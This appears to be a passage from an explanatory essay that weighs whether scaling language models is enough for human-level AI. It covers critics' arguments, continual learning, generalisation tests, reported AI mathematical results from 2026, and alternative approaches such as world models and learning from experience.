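Marcus thinks that neural networks learn patterns among examples without reliably learning the rules behind them. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described a small network trained to copy binary numbers. The training numbers were all even, so they ended in 0. A person would infer that the task was to copy and answer 1111 with 1111. The network answered 1110, because nothing had taught it to put a 1 in the last place. If large models have the same weakness, training on more text will reduce the number of unfamiliar questions, but the models will still be unreliable on the ones that remain.

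Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to what language models learn from. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerves:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model, and the child has used it to learn how objects move, fall and break. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes LeCun's conclusion: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." One objection is that people blind from birth learn to reason perfectly well. But they also learn from touch and movement, which a language model can't do.

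In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to new cases. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but will probably have a worse career than a student who does very well after only 100 hours. He called 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling" and expects a return to an "age of research", because he doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing.

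People may seem to learn quickly only because evolution has already given them much of what they need. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement. But our distant ancestors didn't write software, so he infers from people's skill at mathematics and coding that they have a better method of learning than AI models. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A student who learns to program in a few months already has years of experience with language and reasoning, and Sutskever concedes that neurons may do more computation than we think.

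Richard Sutton, who developed much of reinforcement learning with Andrew Barto, believes that intelligence comes from acting and seeing what happens. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, argued that human data is approaching its limits in fields such as mathematics and coding. They want agents to learn continuously from their own actions over months or years. Rewards would come from results in the world, such as a student's exam result, rather than from a person's opinion of an answer. Sutton does not oppose scale, and its defenders often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. But he thinks language models themselves depend too heavily on human knowledge.

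Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which assesses the field every five years, is often grouped with these critics. Its November 2026 panel included Sara Hooker, who had already written about the slow death of scaling. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the panel found developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

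This claim is about shortages and a change of method, and it doesn't imply a ceiling on ability. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists among its takeaways that progress since 2021 has been unprecedented and that the next five years could be just as surprising. The panel's view is therefore compatible with another Stanford publication, Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), which found that capability "is not plateauing".

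### Four abilities in dispute

The first ability is continual learning. A person in a new job improves with experience, but a language model starts each task with the same weights, plus any notes its software has saved. Sutskever thinks this matters so much that he pictures a superintelligence as an eager 15-year-old who can learn any job, rather than a mind that already knows them all.

Developers can't simply keep training a model on each day's work, because new training tends to overwrite old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write study notes on short passages and then trained it on those notes. Without seeing a passage again, it answered 47 per cent of questions about it correctly, compared with 33 per cent after training on the passage alone. But as it was trained on notes for more passages,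 it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

Saved notes and long context windows partly make up for this. The best models can now complete software tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, and a system that lost track of its work could do few of them. Developers also release new models every few months, so lessons from one model's use can be trained into the next. But test tasks include most of the information they require, whereas much of an experienced employee's value comes from knowing a particular workplace. This may be partly why no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

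People also learn from far fewer examples than AI systems do. Transformer's writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving licence in Florida, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the cars have driven about 130,000 times as far on real roads. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because many of those miles were ordinary taxi trips that the system may not have needed for training, and a learner driver has already spent 16 years watching the world. But even a hundredth of that ratio would be a large difference.

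Once trained, however, language models can learn from very few examples. Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI tests shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent of the first version. An early version of o3 solved 76 per cent in December 2024, although OpenAI had trained it on some of the public puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85 per cent on a harder version in February 2026. A model that learned slowly from trillions of tokens can pick up a new rule from three examples, but it does not retain the rule after the conversation ends.

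The evidence on robust generalisation is mixed. In February 2026 a question spread online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there to be washed, but 42 of 53 models answered "walk", according to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* (2026). In a later study of six open models, the short distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as strongly as the purpose of the trip. This looks like the failure Marcus describes, in which a familiar pattern (short trips are for walking) overrides a simple inference. The top model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.1 per cent for people.

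Failures like these often disappear in the next generation of models, and outsiders can't tell whether the developer improved the model's reasoning or just trained it on similar questions. Sutskever suspects that developers take inspiration from benchmarks when they choose RL tasks, so scores rise faster than real ability. Unpublished problems are therefore a better test. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) tested several AI systems on ten problems from mathematicians' own research, so the systems couldn't rely on memorized answers. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that thirty mathematicians met to grade the answers, and that at least one of four systems gave a passing answer to seven of the ten problems.

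Physical understanding is the weakest of the four. Computer Weekly's *Habilidades da IA aceleram, mais a confiança do público cai* (2026) reports that AI still lags at learning from video and multi-step planning, and that it does badly at household tasks, although it does well in controlled environments. Waymo's cars can handle a complicated physical setting, but with a specialised system that can't do anything else. How much this matters depends on the definition of human-level intelligence, since a system could do most office work without being able to load a dishwasher.

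### Can models find new ideas?

Mathematics is the best available test, because a model can't have memorised the proof of an open problem, and experts or computers can usually check whether a new proof is correct. Early in 2026, in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt called a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad a good baseline for what to expect of AI. Olympiad problems are difficult, but unlike open problems, they have known solutions.

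In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. Within a week, human researchers adapted the core technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). This is some of the best evidence that a model has found a new idea, because people could apply the technique to a problem the model had not been given.

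In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to settle for almost 90 years. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed. He pointed out in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* that there are many polynomials, and a machine can check far more of them than a person can.

OpenAI gave a later model about 4,000 problems and in October announced solutions to at least 372. These include 90 of the 500 most prominent open problems, according to a ranking cited in *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026). People gave the model little guidance, usually just a single prompt, and each solution took an average of about three hours' worth of computation.

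One of the October results was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. The places where it equals zero determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from a well-understood set, every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had ruled out other zeros only in a region near the line where the real part is 1, and that region became ever thinner higher up the complex plane. OpenAI's model proved that a strip of fixed width contains no zeros.

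Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, found with Claude, of the full hypothesis. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating called the October result a "colossal shock" and the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" (Hindustan Times, 2026, *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*).

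A checker can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it contains an idea people can use elsewhere. Others have since cut this proof to 76,000 lines, and leading mathematicians are beginning to understand it, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. Alpöge also guided the approach, although he wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end. It will take time to learn how much of the proof is new and how much is an extremely long combination of known ideas. Human proofs mostly combine known ideas too, so finding that this one does would not sharply distinguish models from people.

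In December Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem with a counterexample found by an internal model, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space leaves some closed subspace in place, other than zero and the whole space. A rotation of ordinary space, for example, leaves its axis in place. The model constructed an operator that leaves no such subspace in place.

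Blumberg's objection does not apply here. Anyone can check the Jacobian counterexample by multiplying out polynomials, but a Hilbert space has infinitely many subspaces, and only a proof can rule out all of them for a given operator.

Counterexamples also make up only a minority of AI's results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a full year was four.

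These results refute the strong claim that language models can't reason beyond their training data, but they reveal less about the limits that remain. OpenAI has not said which of the 4,000 problems its model failed to solve (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). The failures, more than 90 per cent of the total, might be random or concentrated in problems that require a new theory. The model also worked on questions that people had already posed, and choosing a good question is a large part of research.

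### Work without an answer key

A way to check answers provides the reward for RL and also lets people discard the failures. OpenAI could let its model try 4,000 problems and announce the 9 per cent that worked. If the failed attempts had also produced plausible papers, a reader who couldn't check them would have been left with a pile in which about nine in ten were wrong. A drug company can't sort its candidates this way, because it can't run 4,000 clinical trials to find 372 good drugs.

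Even in mathematics, checking is becoming the slow part. Only 127 of OpenAI's 372 solutions came with computer-checkable proofs, and many of the papers run to over 100 pages. OpenAI later withdrew three papers that had no computer-checkable proof. In an open letter, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, warned that using open problems as a benchmark could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. A proof checker can't measure understanding, so training a model to pass its checks doesn't directly reward proofs that add to understanding.

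In the natural sciences, the final check is an experiment. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failure on an extremely hard problem proves little, but even a promising theory from a model could not be confirmed until someone tested it. The AI Index found that the best systems scored below 20 per cent on reproducing published astrophysics papers. On another test of research work, the best system scored 38.8 per cent, compared with 83.5 per cent for people with doctorates. These figures date from early 2026 or before, and models have improved a lot since then.

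Counting discoveries can exaggerate progress when some matter much more than others, as in computer security. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that people were disclosing software flaws faster than before, but that the acceleration was generally smaller for severe flaws. The number of flaws that attackers had actually exploited also grew much more slowly than the number of known flaws. These results are a reason to prefer a fixed list of important problems, such as djbinder's.

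Success in fields where results can be checked could still carry over to others, because much of legal, medical and managerial work consists of steps that someone can check. Marcus's doubts about open-ended work have held up better than his doubts about reasoning, but models are also improving at hard-to-score tasks.

### What the alternatives have shown

LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is developing world models, which predict how a situation will change and what effect an action would have. Its approach derives from his Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A model that generates video has to predict every pixel, including the movement of each leaf on a tree. JEPA first compresses the scene into a short list of numbers and predicts only those:

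error = distance between P(E(now), action) and E(later)

Network E compresses the scene, and network P makes the prediction. Training makes the error small, but E could achieve that by giving every scene the same numbers, so designers need extra techniques to prevent this. To plan, the system predicts the results of several actions and picks the action whose result is closest to the goal.

Meta trained one version, V-JEPA 2, on over a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. It then picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar laboratories in about 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. This is good evidence that a system can learn about the physical world by watching video and then need little training on robot data. But these were short, simple tasks, and nobody has shown that such a model can plan a product launch, which its advocates hope it will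 do. The large AI laboratories are also building world models, so the approach may end up supplementing language models instead of replacing them.

RL from scratch has the most impressive record, but in a narrow area. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate, and beat the best existing program in each. These games have exact rules, a clear winner and a perfect simulator that takes very little compute to run. Most real-world tasks have none of these, and an agent that starts with random actions might never write a working program by accident. Silver has left Google DeepMind and founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience. The company has not yet shown that the method works outside settings like games.

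Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules, as Marcus has long recommended. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which used formal logic, scored 28 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for silver. A year later Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for gold, while working in ordinary language. That seemed to favour plain language models, but the Riemann proof depended on Lean for verification, and coding agents constantly run ordinary programs. Marcus counts a language model that uses such tools as neurosymbolic, which is reasonable. However, developers produced these systems by training a general model to use existing software, not by building symbols into the network.

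### Is a new idea still scaling?

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "scaling" means. If it means training the same kind of model on more text with more compute, the critics were right that it would not be enough, because reasoning models already needed RL as well. If it means using any method that improves with more compute, then world models and AlphaZero count too, and almost no result could show that scaling is not enough. Sutskever said "I wouldn't even call it scaling" about the large amounts of compute now going into RL, and preferred to ask whether developers could use their compute more productively.

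Both sides have changed their claims. In 2022 de Freitas said that everything was about scale, whereas Kaplan now gives algorithms most of the credit for recent progress. Marcus has shifted his emphasis from an approaching wall to the claim that scaling alone won't produce AGI. His *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* lists Altman, Sutskever, LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among those who no longer believe in pure scaling. He adds that scaling has not led to AGI, which is true but doesn't show that it never will.

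His headline goes further than the remark it is based on. Altman said he would bet that someone can find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. He did not say that AGI requires one. He also suggested using AI to help find it. This raises the possibility, which neither side considered much in 2022, that current methods might fall short of human-level intelligence and still be good enough to find the method that reaches it.

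It is unclear how much compute that search would take. Sutskever pointed out that the transformer's inventors used no more than 64 GPUs for any one experiment, equivalent to about two of today's, so finding an equally important idea might take little compute. Patel replied that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales.
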